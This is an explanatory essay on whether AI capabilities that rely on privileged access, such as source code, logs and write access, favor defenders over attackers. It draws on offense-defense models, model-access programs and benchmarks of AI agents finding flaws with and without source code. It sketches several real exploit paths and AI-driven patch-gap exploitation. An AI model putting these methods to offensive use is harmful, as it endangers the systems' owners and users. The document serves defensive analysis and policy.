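# AI capabilities that favor defenders because they need privileged data or system access

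## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

Some uses of AI in security work much better for the people who own or run a system than for an outsider trying to break into it, even when both use the same model. For example, a company that sells payroll software can give the model its private source code, the program as its engineers wrote it, and ask where the security is weak. An outsider without the code can open an account, send the running product unusual requests and look at the replies, but the model then has to infer things that the company's model can read in the code. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, a security vendor's account of its own tests, describes access to source code as something that defenders have and outside attackers lack.

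Privileged access means data or system rights that an owner or operator has and an outsider does not, such as source code, logs, customer records and permission to change a system. The claim is that some AI capabilities favor defenders because they depend on privileged access, which attackers usually lack, and that it therefore matters less who gets a new AI model first for those capabilities. An attacker with an early copy would still lack the access needed to use them.

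The second step doesn't follow from the first automatically, and a little notation shows why. Let D(m) be how well a defender with privileged access does on a task using model m, and A(m) how well an attacker without it does using the same model on the same budget. The difference, D(m) − A(m), is the value of access: how much better the task goes with privileged access than without it. (One can also measure it in cost, as the money saved in reaching the same result.) Now suppose a newer model, n, reaches attackers while the defender is still using m. The defender stays ahead only if D(m) is greater than A(n). Subtract A(m) from both sides and the condition becomes

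D(m) − A(m) > A(n) − A(m).

So the value of access has to exceed what the attacker gains from the newer model.

Suppose a program has ten security flaws. The old model finds eight of them with the source code and two without it, so the value of access is six flaws. If the newer model finds four without the source code, an attacker who gets it early gains two flaws, but the company is still well ahead with eight. If the source code had helped the old model find only three flaws instead of two, the same newer model would put the attacker ahead. Counting flaws is a crude measure, since an attacker may need only one that the company missed.

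A newer model can perform much better than its predecessor. The security firm Irregular tests AI models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the easiest group of challenges rose from 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Privileged access has to give a large advantage to outweigh gains of that size.

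### Two kinds of access

The word "access" has two meanings in this debate. Model access is permission to use a given AI model, and the model's developer usually decides who has it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

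Developers don't always have this much control. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) distinguishes three situations. In the first, one or a few organizations hold the most capable models and restrict who uses them. In the second, they hold the models but struggle to police their use, because there are too many users and requests or because a user they turn away can go to a less scrupulous provider. In the third, capable models have spread so widely, for instance through open release, that nobody can do much to control who uses them.

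Access sequencing means deciding who may use a capable model before others get it, and for how long. It works best in the first of Lohn's situations and hardly at all once models have spread. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the broader strategy of shaping model access to give defenders an advantage "differential access".

Privileged access comes from having written the program, running the network, or holding a particular job, not from an AI developer. The payroll company has it from its first day in business, whichever model it uses. Employees have some of it too, which is why Lohn lists insiders among the threats. A disgruntled employee can do serious damage with little technical skill.

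Someone can have privileged access but little model access, or the reverse. A small bank may hold years of records from its own network but have only a public model to analyze them. That model may well refuse the job, because the generally available models of at least one leading developer block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A criminal group may run an openly released model with no restrictions but never have been inside the bank's network. The claim depends on whether advantages like the bank's records can make up for a weaker model.

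Privileged access includes privileged data and write access. Privileged data is what an owner can read and an outsider can't, such as source code, logs or customer records. Write access is permission to change a system, for example to install a fix or alter a setting. Lohn lists many things that defenders control, including network connections, firewalls, password rules and each user's permissions. An attacker can't change these, at least until a break-in succeeds.

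Different defenders often hold the privileged data and the system access. A hospital that buys payroll software can decide when to install an update, which computers may connect to it and which staff may log in, but it never sees the source code. The vendor's engineers can read all the code but can't access the hospital's computers. Lohn also notes that the target of an attack and its defender need not be the same organization, since a company may get its antivirus software from one supplier and its protection against floods of junk traffic from another. So when someone says that "the defender" has privileged access, it helps to ask which defender has access to what. If an AI model finds a flaw for somebody who can't change the system, that person can only warn someone else.

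### Security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to break security. The official US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, covers weaknesses in an organization's procedures and internal controls as well as in its computer systems. For example, the page that displays a payslip in the payroll product might fail to check that the payslip belongs to the person asking for it.

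Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that "misuses a vulnerability to attack a system". Here it could be a short script that requests and saves payslip number 1, then number 2, and so on. Finding the missing check and writing the script are separate jobs, and an attacker needs both done. The company can start on a repair as soon as it has found the flaw, though a working exploit helps to prove that the flaw is real.

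A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability, in this case perhaps a line or two of code that adds the check. It protects only the systems that have it installed. If the company runs the payroll product on its own servers, one installation protects every client, but if 500 clients run their own copies, each must install the patch, and the script still works against any that haven't.

Clients who run their own copies of the program normally receive a binary, its compiled form. A binary contains processor instructions, usually without the names and comments that make source code readable. Specialists can still work out much of what the program does from the binary, which is called reverse engineering. An attacker who can buy the program therefore starts with more information than one who can reach only a website, but less than the company has.

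In black-box testing, the tester works only with the running product, while in white-box testing the tester also reads the source code. NIST's *White Box Testing* says the second method assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the internal structure of what is being tested. The labels describe the tester's access to the program, and IEEE's reference page *Glass box* calls the distinction "a statement about access and visibility". A company's payroll program can therefore be a white box to the company and a black box to an outsider at the same time.

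"Grey-box" testing falls between black-box and white-box testing, but authors use the term differently. Some mean that the tester has a login and some design documents, while others mean that the tester has the binary or part of the source code. The term alone doesn't establish whether the tester saw source code, which is the detail that matters for judging the value of access.

Telemetry means the records that computers and networks produce about their own activity. The payroll company's telemetry might show that an employee's account logged in at three in the morning and requested 4,000 payslips in ten minutes. The company can read those records at any time, while an intruder must first break into wherever the company stores them. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on how AI affects organizations with weaker security, AI can also search logs and network traffic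 to list the devices and software that an organization runs, which many organizations don't fully know.

### The offense-defense balance

The claim draws on the offense-defense balance, an idea from international relations that the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed in 1978 as a way to judge how likely conflict is. Roughly, both sides have less reason to attack if a technology helps defense more than offense, and more reason if it helps offense more. Lohn notes that defense has the advantage on land, where the rule of thumb is that an invader needs about three times the defender's force. Many people believe offense has the advantage in computer security, though scholars disagree about this. The usual argument for offense, given by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), is that defenders must secure everything they have exposed, while attackers need to succeed only once.

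Lohn doubts that anyone can define a single balance between offense and defense, because people measure it in several ways. One measure is what each side spends, which is hard to estimate. In an earlier study that Lohn helped produce, cost estimates for offensive operations varied by six orders of magnitude. Other measures include the damage done, the pressure a small country can put on a large one, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. A technology could shift the balance toward defense by one measure and toward offense by another. Lohn concludes that the useful question is whether AI moves the current situation toward offense or defense, and that this question has no single answer for computer security as a whole.

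Privileged access accounts for only some of the arguments that defenders have an advantage. From earlier writing on the subject, Lohn collects nine arguments for an advantage to defense and nine for an advantage to offense. At least three of the nine defensive arguments rest on privileged access: defenders set up the systems on which any attack takes place, they can observe their own networks, and they can run as much computing on their own machines as they can afford. For example, a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, whereas an intruder who scanned it or sent it elsewhere for scanning would risk detection. Other defensive arguments don't depend on privileged access, such as that defenders outnumber attackers and that attackers have to worry about arrest or retaliation.

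A capability can therefore favor defenders while the overall balance moves toward attackers. Reading source code may help the payroll company more than anyone who wants to rob it, but AI may at the same time speed up the slow preparatory stages of an attack. Lohn thinks this would weaken one of the defender's traditional advantages. CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works, concludes that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do if the AI is reliable and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of vulnerabilities and new methods of attack. It regards that outcome as "far from guaranteed".

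### Why the question is pressing

By late 2026, public AI models can find and exploit software flaws, and developers release the strongest versions to selected defenders first. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find, in six hours, a critical vulnerability in an add-on that more than 40,000 WordPress websites use. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run without human help. Anthropic gave the first of its Mythos models to a small group of organizations in April, under a program called Project Glasswing, and now offers vetted security teams three tiers of model access. OpenAI also has a trusted-access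 program. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) argues that such programs create a new power center, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. The balance between attack and defense depends in part on choices about model access, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the claim about privileged access holds, developers could release capabilities that depend on such access sooner and to more people, and their choices would matter most for capabilities that work equally well for outsiders.

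People debate this claim mostly in computer security, but the same structure appears wherever one party holds records that others can't see. A bank can use a model to look for fraud across all its customers' payments, while a thief with a stolen card sees only their own purchases. A hospital network can search its patient records for a cluster of unusual infections, and someone who released the pathogen on purpose would ordinarily have no way to read or alter those records. These cases don't involve source code or exploits, but the defender still has privileged data, and the bank also has write access because it can stop a payment.

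## How to tell whether a capability favors defenders by its structure

Many AI capabilities help both sides in computer security. A model that lets an attacker find flaws quickly also lets a defender find and fix them first, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Privileged access alone doesn't settle which side gains more. A company may hold records that add little to the task, or learn about flaws that it has no staff to repair. A capability favors defenders by its structure, meaning whoever has the model, if it passes four tests:

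1. The task goes much worse without the privileged access.
2. Attackers lack that access and cannot cheaply replace it.
3. The output helps its holder defend more than it would help an attacker who saw it.
4. The holder can act on the output.

Suppose a thief is using a stolen employee account at a payroll company. A model needs the company's login records to look for accounts that behave oddly, so it does much worse at this task without privileged access. By contrast, a model can use public information to write a convincing email asking an employee for a password, though the company's internal phone list might improve the email a little.

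Private access to source code favors defenders less when attackers can find a substitute for it. If a company runs its product only on its own servers, an outsider would have to steal the code to read it. But if the company sells the program as a binary, a model that is good at reverse engineering gives any buyer much of what the source code would have. The company's advantage can therefore shrink without any leak as models get better at reading binaries.

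How much an output would help an attacker depends on the task. A list of suspicious accounts helps the company far more than the thief, because the company can lock the accounts, while the thief would learn only which ones to abandon. But an attacker who saw a list of unrepaired flaws could exploit each one until the company fixed it. A fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. For example, security fixes for Firefox appear in its public code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

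Finally, the holder needs the staff to act as well as the right to do so. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on repairing security flaws, up from about 10% a year ago, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a team that learns of flaws faster than it can repair them. In the model, the backlog grows, the team gets worse at sorting urgent flaws from minor ones, and systems stay exposed for longer. A team that learns of fifteen flaws a week and can repair ten has 260 waiting after a year. Those flaws existed before anyone found them, so listing them does no harm by itself, but the backlog becomes dangerous if the list leaks or attackers find the same flaws.

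### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

The tests don't show how much defenders gain from having source code that attackers lack. Programmers debated a version of this question long before AI. Some argued that publishing source code makes software safer because more people can look for flaws, while others argued that it mostly helps attackers. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proved that under standard assumptions publishing the code makes no difference to security.

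The proof starts from reliability growth theory, which describes how software improves as people test and repair it. Imagine testers who try a program at random and repair every flaw they find. Each flaw has its own chance, ε, of showing up in any one hour, so the chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−εt). Common flaws disappear early and the ones that remain are rare. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, adds up the remaining flaws and finds that the chance of the next hour's testing turning one up is about

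K/t,

where K depends on the quality of the code at the start, and a lower K means better code. Halving the chance therefore takes twice as much testing in total.

The result comes from how the flaws are distributed. In Anderson's derivation, the density of flaws with chance ε of showing up per hour is about K/ε, so roughly as many flaws show up once every 100 to 1,000 hours as once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. After t hours, the remaining flaws show up at a total rate of K/t, which is the integral of ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) over all values of ε.

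Suppose nobody has the source code and this makes flaws λ times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing then find only as many flaws as t/λ hours would with the source, and someone with the source would find a remaining flaw at a rate of λK/t. But attackers don't have the source either and are also λ times slower, so their rate is still K/t. If λ is 5, a flaw that used to take ten minutes to find takes 50 minutes, but a program that needed 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures still needs 10,000.

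In the case that matters for privileged access, only the attackers lack the source, so the defenders' hours count in full and the attackers' chance of finding a flaw in an hour is K/(λt). Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. With K = 1, t = 10,000 hours and λ = 4, an attacker would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in an hour with the source and a 1 in 40,000 chance without it.

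Anderson doubted that companies keep this advantage for long. A vendor might pay dozens of testers to work with the source for some months, then give the product to tens of thousands of outside testers who don't have it. The outsiders' hours soon far outweigh the insiders', even if λ is as large as 100, so almost all the testing is done without the source, as attackers' testing is. The vendor stops paying insiders because each further flaw costs more to find. A model that reads code cheaply could change this by letting the vendor keep testing with the source for much longer.

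The theorem assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) notes that Anderson ran no experiment to check the model, though Anderson does cite vulnerability data that fit the model's prediction of slow improvement. Anderson never expected the assumptions to hold exactly, and devotes most of the original paper to how real systems break the symmetry between attack and defense.

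The K/t relationship holds only at equilibrium, so a sudden change can favor one side for a while. For example, when a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can quickly check whether it works on a program with public source code, but building the same attack against a closed program takes longer. Repairs are also slow. IBM used to fix a flaw in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported it, and customers may sensibly delay an update that could crash a critical system. New code brings new flaws, so a vendor that adds code faster ends up with less dependable software.

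Hostile testers find more flaws than testers paid by the vendor, and a second tester may quickly find several flaws in a program that looked reliable to the first. Flaws can also be related, as they were in the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. Few people outside the payment industry paid attention to these devices for many years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more attacks soon followed and made the technology largely ineffective.

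### Adding AI to the model

The following extension is this text's own illustration and does not come from Anderson. Suppose AI multiplies the defenders' testing by a, so that t hours count as at hours, and lets attackers make b times as many tries per hour. Suppose it also changes how much the missing source code slows attackers, from λ to λ′. Attackers then succeed at a rate of

bK/(λ′at)

per hour. Dividing by the old rate, K/(λt), shows that AI has multiplied it by (b/a) × (λ/λ′). If both sides speed up equally, b/a is 1 and only the change in λ matters.

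| Case (K = 1, t = 10,000) | a | b | λ′ | Attackers' rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Both sides ten times faster, source code matters as much as before | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Both sides ten times faster, source code matters half as much | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Both sides ten times faster, source code matters twice as much | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1 in 80,000 |
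| Defenders twenty times faster, attackers ten times, source code matters half as much | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Only attackers faster, source code matters half as much | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

In the third row, the attackers' rate doubles even though both sides speed up equally. Defenders would have to speed up twice as much as attackers to cancel that out, as in the fifth row.

Lacking the source code might matter less as models improve, because better models can learn more from a binary or a running product. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on generating attack scenarios for cyber defense exercises, predicts that the advantage of white-box access will narrow as AI improves, but this is a remark about future work, not a measurement. The advantage would grow if models improved faster at reading code than at probing a finished product. The formula doesn't determine which will happen, so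 λ′ has to be measured experimentally.

The formula also makes defenders look better off than they are, because it assumes that they have already done all their testing with AI. On the day a new model comes out, the payroll company has only its 10,000 hours of ordinary testing, and attackers with the model succeed at the rate in the last row, 1 in 2,000. Each hour of testing with AI then adds the equivalent of ten ordinary hours. The rate falls to 1 in 20,000 after 9,000 hours of AI testing and returns to the original 1 in 40,000 after 19,000. By running 200 copies of the model at once, the company could do those 19,000 hours in about four days if it could repair flaws as fast as the copies found them. This delay is the main reason to give defenders a model first. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) reports that large US technology firms with early access to a model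 more than doubled their flaw disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an attacker and a defender racing to find the same flaw, each at its own rate. The attacker's chance of finding it first is the attacker's rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With equal effort, an attacker who works at a quarter of the defender's speed for lack of source code finds the flaw first 20% of the time, and one who works at half the defender's speed does so a third of the time. Making both sides ten times faster doesn't change these odds.

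In that model, the attacker also sees how much the defender has invested before deciding how hard to search, whereas the formula above treats a and b as independent. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents an economic model in which the more a defender invests in AI, the more an attacker gains by investing in AI to wear those defenses down. A defender who raises a may therefore face a higher b.

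### When hidden information stays useful

Anderson's λ is a fixed handicap, but attackers can learn. Peter Swire, a law professor, built a model of when disclosing information helps security and when hiding it does. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the answer depends on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Supporters of open source software assume that it helps defenders a lot and attackers very little. Military planners assume the opposite, which is why an army doesn't publish the location of its booby traps. Disclosure can also help both sides a lot, as a warning about an unpatched flaw does, or make little difference to either. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model semi-mathematical because it uses high and low rankings instead of numbers.

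The ranking can change as attackers learn. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares a hidden pit with a hidden camera. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who sees or hears about the fall will walk around the pit next time. The camera can record many trespassers without any of them noticing it.

Keeping source code private protects a program less as attackers get more tries at it. An attacker who buys a payroll program can attack it thousands of times on a private computer and learn something from each failure. Swire and Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, discussed a limit to this on a mailing list (Aitel 2004): an attacker can't always do it when the program runs on someone else's system. If the company offers its product only as a website, every attempt passes through its servers, where it can record the attempts and block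 the account. AI makes repeated attempts easier, so it should weaken the protection of hidden code fastest where attackers can make those attempts in private.

A thief can use a stolen account for weeks without learning what telemetry the company collects about it. Locking the account reveals something, though, because the thief can then guess what the telemetry showed.

Swire also found that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command to make them install a fix. The payroll company is in this position if its clients run their own copies, because the announcement of a patch also reaches attackers. A company that runs every copy itself can install the patch before announcing it.

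### What changes as both sides invest more

In Anderson's model, speeding up both sides equally changes nothing unless λ also changes. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) reaches a different result because the defender in its model can eventually run out of flaws to find.

They count zero-days, flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Let N be the number of flaws in the system, and measure the attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, the attacker can expect

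min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

zero-days. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, one unit each gives the attacker 0.9 zero-days, five units give 2.5, eight give 1.6 and ten give none. Greater investment by both sides at first helps the attacker, who finds flaws that the defender happened to miss, and later helps the defender, who has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

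This pattern arises when four conditions hold: full protection at any one point defeats an attack there, the defender can afford full protection everywhere, the attacker can find gaps when the defender spends less, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. Missile defense probably doesn't follow the pattern, because a ship's interceptors would get in each other's way if it launched enough to fill the sky.

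Privileged access changes how many zero-days the attacker can expect, but that number still rises and then falls as both sides put in more effort. Suppose that, without the source code, each unit of the attacker's effort is worth a quarter as much as the defender's. If both sides spend two units, the attacker can expect 0.4 zero-days. If AI then raises both sides to eight units and makes the attacker's effort worth half as much as the defender's, the figure doubles to 0.8. At nine and a half units it falls to about 0.24, and at ten the defender knows every flaw, so the attacker's lack of source code no longer matters.

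It isn't clear where real software lies on this curve. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* describes a bad case, a system with a million flaws that each take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one of them, while a defender who tests for a million hours has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found that flaw. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the attacker needs 100 hours and the defender's chance rises to only about 1%. Software like this would stay in the phase that favors attackers for a very long time.

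Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are related, contrary to the simple version of the model. The Linux kernel's rules for reporting security bugs require people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle these reports, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that they had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He also said that cases of different people finding the same bug, which had never happened before, now occurred every day.

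Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find favors the defender, since repairing a flaw is more useful if attackers would also have found it. But this holds only if the repair comes quickly, and overlap also means an attacker may find the flaw on the same day. The overlap is also only partial. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave AI models files containing real flaws that AI had found earlier. Together the models found most of them again, but no single run found most of them. Repeated runs found more, and spreading the same number of runs over several models found even more, because the models missed different flaws. A defender who uses only one model can expect attackers using other models to find some of the flaws it missed.

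Defenders also have to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker who invests will beat a defender who doesn't, whatever the long-run balance between attack and defense. A company that buys no AI tools gets little of the defensive benefit available to it, while attackers become more capable as they invest.

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the clearest current example of a defender trying to find every flaw. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that "the defects are finite" and defenders can finally find them all. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more that nobody had disclosed, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may be in code that Mozilla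 added after April, but the first search probably missed others. Firefox's source code is public, so Mozilla had no advantage over attackers in reading it. It did have early access to the model and the right to change the official version of the browser.

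## Finding flaws in software with its source code

In 2026, two research teams measured something close to Anderson's λ, the handicap of working without source code, by giving AI agents the same programs with and without their code.

### What an agent does with the code

*How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a set of prompts that GitHub's security researchers run with a language model. The model first divides a program into components. For each one, it records where input arrives from outside and what an ordinary user is supposed to be able to do there. It then suggests types of flaw that the component might have. In a separate step, the model starts afresh and checks each suggestion against the code. It has to give file names and line numbers and describe a realistic attack, and the prompt includes a reminder that there may be no flaw.

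This process found a flaw in Outline, a program that teams use to write and share documents. The code for adding a person to a document checked that the requester had permission to manage its users, but the code for adding a group checked only for permission to edit. An editor could therefore become an administrator by adding a group they belonged to and giving it administrator rights. The model identified the difference between the two checks and wrote out the attack step by step, and the researchers confirmed it on a test copy. An outsider with an account could have sent the same request, but only if they had thought to try it.

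An agent with the code can also follow data through the program. In the chat program Rocket.Chat, one function compared the password a user typed with the stored one. The comparison takes a moment, so the function returned a placeholder before the result was ready. The calling code didn't wait for the result and treated the placeholder as a yes, so any password worked. The model found this flaw by following the password check through several files. Someone without the code could have found it by trying one wrong password, but only by sending it to a particular account service that some Rocket.Chat installations use.

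The last step is to try the attack on a running copy. At Escape, a company that sells AI penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system), one agent reads the code before the others send any requests. It lists the addresses the program responds to, the code behind each one, and where permission checks are missing. Other agents then try these leads on the live application, and a flaw goes into the report only if the attack works.

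Human testers with the source code could always do these things, but reading the code took them too long. In an account published by SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, Ed Skoudis says that for 15 years a team of sixteen penetration testers consulted clients' source code only after noticing something suspicious in the running product. Now an AI agent reads the code first, and the team commonly finds five critical flaws on the first day in systems that a skilled person tested the year before. In one demonstration, a model extracted the relevant parts of a 1.7-million-line program and built a small working copy of the suspect code in about a minute.

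### The AnonVul benchmark

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnonVul, a benchmark for measuring how much source code helps in finding flaws. It contains 132 real flaws from open-source programs written in nine programming languages. All are business-logic flaws, in which a program breaks its own rules about who may do what. For example, Graylog, a program for managing logs, was supposed to let users with read-only rights create access tokens (keys that stand in for a login) only for their own accounts. The program checked that the user was allowed to create tokens but not whose account the token was for, so a read-only user could create one for an administrator and act as that administrator.

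These flaws are public, and descriptions of them may have been in a model's training data, so the team disguised every program by changing names, web addresses and other identifying details. Graylog, for example, became "operations-console". A hidden monitor checked for the forbidden effect itself, such as a token issued for the wrong person, so an agent couldn't score just by claiming success.

Six agent systems attacked each program in two settings. In one, they had only the running program and an ordinary user's login. In the other, which the benchmark calls "greybox", they also had a read-only copy of the source code. Each system had one attempt per flaw in each setting, limited to 20 minutes and $5.

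| Model | Flaws found without source, of 132 | Flaws found with source, of 132 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 (19.70%) | 35 (26.52%) | 6.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 (15.91%) | 28 (21.21%) | 5.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 (11.36%) | 33 (25.00%) | 13.64 |
| GLM 5.2 | 18 (13.64%) | 28 (21.21%) | 7.58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6 (4.55%) | 9 (6.82%) | 2.27 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 (1.52%) | 10 (7.58%) | 6.06 |
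| All attempts pooled | 88 of 792 (11.11%) | 143 of 792 (18.06%) | 6.94 |

Every system did better with the source code, and together they succeeded about 1.6 times as often. The gain ranged from three extra flaws for Kimi K2.6 to eighteen for GPT-5.4. A system's performance without the code poorly predicted how much the code would help it.

Together, the systems found 63 of the 132 flaws: 36 both with and without the source code, 22 only with it and 5 only without it. The systems had a single attempt per setting, so some of the 22 and some of the 5 must be due to luck. When the team repeated a selection of runs, several successes turned into failures. But a split of 22 to 5 would be very unlikely if the code made no difference.

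Having the code saves an agent a lot of guessing. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked a program called Liferay without its code, it spent 50 of its 72 actions trying possible web addresses one at a time. But an agent with the code doesn't always use what it reads. In n8n, a program for automating office tasks, Kimi K2.6 noticed that the function for stopping a running job didn't check whose job it was, yet it didn't try to stop another user's job, which the flaw would have allowed.

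The team also restored the product names and versions for 20 of the flaws, so agents knew which program they were attacking. The success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83% (from 51 to 98 of 240 attempts). That is a larger proportional gain than the source code gave in the main experiment, although the team had chosen these 20 for their mix of earlier successes and failures. On the file server Copyparty, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts with the disguise and in all 12 without it. The names sometimes misled agents too. Seventeen attempts that had succeeded with the disguise failed without it, and on the code-hosting program Gitea, Kimi K2.6 spent its run pursuing old, unrelated flaws.

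So an outsider's model may already contain a good deal of information about a famous open-source program, which partly makes up for not having its code. It will contain much less about a payroll program that one company wrote for its own use, and the disguised results are probably the better guide for such programs.

AnonVul does not show how much source code helps the strongest models or agents with a much larger budget. The researchers gave agents an hour and $50 per attempt on ten flaws that no system had found. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its attempts because of its developer's safeguards. The other systems succeeded five times without the source code and three times with it. These are too few successes to compare, but they give no sign that source code helps more in a longer search.

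### Which flaws are hard to see from outside

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, measured a larger effect. They wrote 20 tiny programs, none longer than 44 lines, and planted one flaw in each. Over 600 runs with three models, including GPT-5.2, agents found and proved the flaw 32.7% of the time from outside and 67.0% of the time with the source code. An agent can read 44 lines at a glance, whereas in a large program much of the work lies in finding the right 44 lines, so these figures probably exaggerate the advantage. The results for individual flaws are more informative:

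| Planted flaw | Proved without source | Proved with source |
|---|---|---|
| Login form passes the user's text into a database command | 100% | 100% |
| File download accepts any location on the server | 100% | 100% |
| Program doesn't properly verify the signature on a login token | 40% | 100% |
| Program contains a built-in privileged password | 0% | 73% |
| Program reads memory beyond the end of a list | 0% | 100% |
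| Overlong input overwrites the program's memory | 0% | 0% |

Source code made no difference to the first two flaws, which have well-known tests and obvious results. For example, an agent doesn't need the source to recognize a flaw when a request for the server's password file returns that file. A built-in password is easy to spot in the code but almost impossible to guess. On average, source code raised the success rate from 61% to 88% for the ten web programs and from 5% to 46% for the ten written in C. Most of the flaws in the C programs produced little that an outsider could interpret, and the outside agents could only connect to these programs over a network, with no binary to study.

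In the last row, agents with the source code named the right type of flaw in every run but never proved it with an exploit. A defender can repair a flaw without an exploit, so David and Gervais's measure understates how much the code helps its owner. If correctly naming the flaw counts as success, the rate with source code rises from 67.0% to 83.3%, while the rate without it stays at 32.7%.

Source code helps little when the flaw isn't in it. XBOW (2026), which sells AI penetration tests of live websites, found Claude Mythos Preview excellent at reasoning about source code. But many exploitable problems came from configuration, installation, or safe components combined in an unsafe way. XBOW has a commercial reason to stress this, though the point is old in software security. A payroll program with no flaws in its code is still open to attack if a client leaves the administrator's page reachable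 from the internet, and an outsider can find that page without reading any code.

### What companies report from their own tests

Companies that sell AI penetration tests report figures from real customers, and some of those figures are much larger. *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting*, by Shaun Brown of the security company Aikido, draws on more than 1,000 of the company's tests. It reports that tests with source code found seven times more high-severity and critical flaws and needed 15 agent launches per finding, against 31 for tests without the code (which Aikido calls "greybox", the opposite of AnonVul's usage). Aikido gains when customers share their code, because it sells these tests and its product can also write repairs if it has the code.

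The comparison also involves different customers. Those who share their code may have newer and less tested software, larger applications, or engineers who set up the test more carefully. Any of these would raise the number of serious findings even if reading the code didn't help. The bias could go the other way if the companies most willing to share code are more careful and have fewer flaws in their software. The two figures don't match well either. Halving the launches per finding should only double the findings from the same number of launches, so a sevenfold difference means that the tests with code launched more agents in total or that a larger share of their findings were serious.

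A fairer test runs the same product on the same application with and without source code, as Escape did with its own product, Cascade. According to Escape's *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark*, source code raised the number of confirmed findings from 12 to 28 on Photoview, a photo gallery, and from 26 to 28 on Fider, a tool for collecting user feedback. The extra findings were of medium or low severity. Cascade found seven high-severity flaws on Photoview and four on Fider both with and without the code, and Escape says the code revealed none that testing from outside had missed. On Duck Store, an application that Escape built for the test, the code raised high-severity findings from 14 to 15.

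Escape's interest is nearly the reverse of Aikido's. Many of its customers can't or won't share their code, and it wants to show that testing from outside is good enough for them. Its own staff ran the tests and assigned the severities. Fider and Photoview are public projects, so the models may have already known something about them. The two applications had only eleven high-severity flaws in total, too few to show that source code never helps with serious flaws. The result does give reason to doubt a sevenfold advantage.

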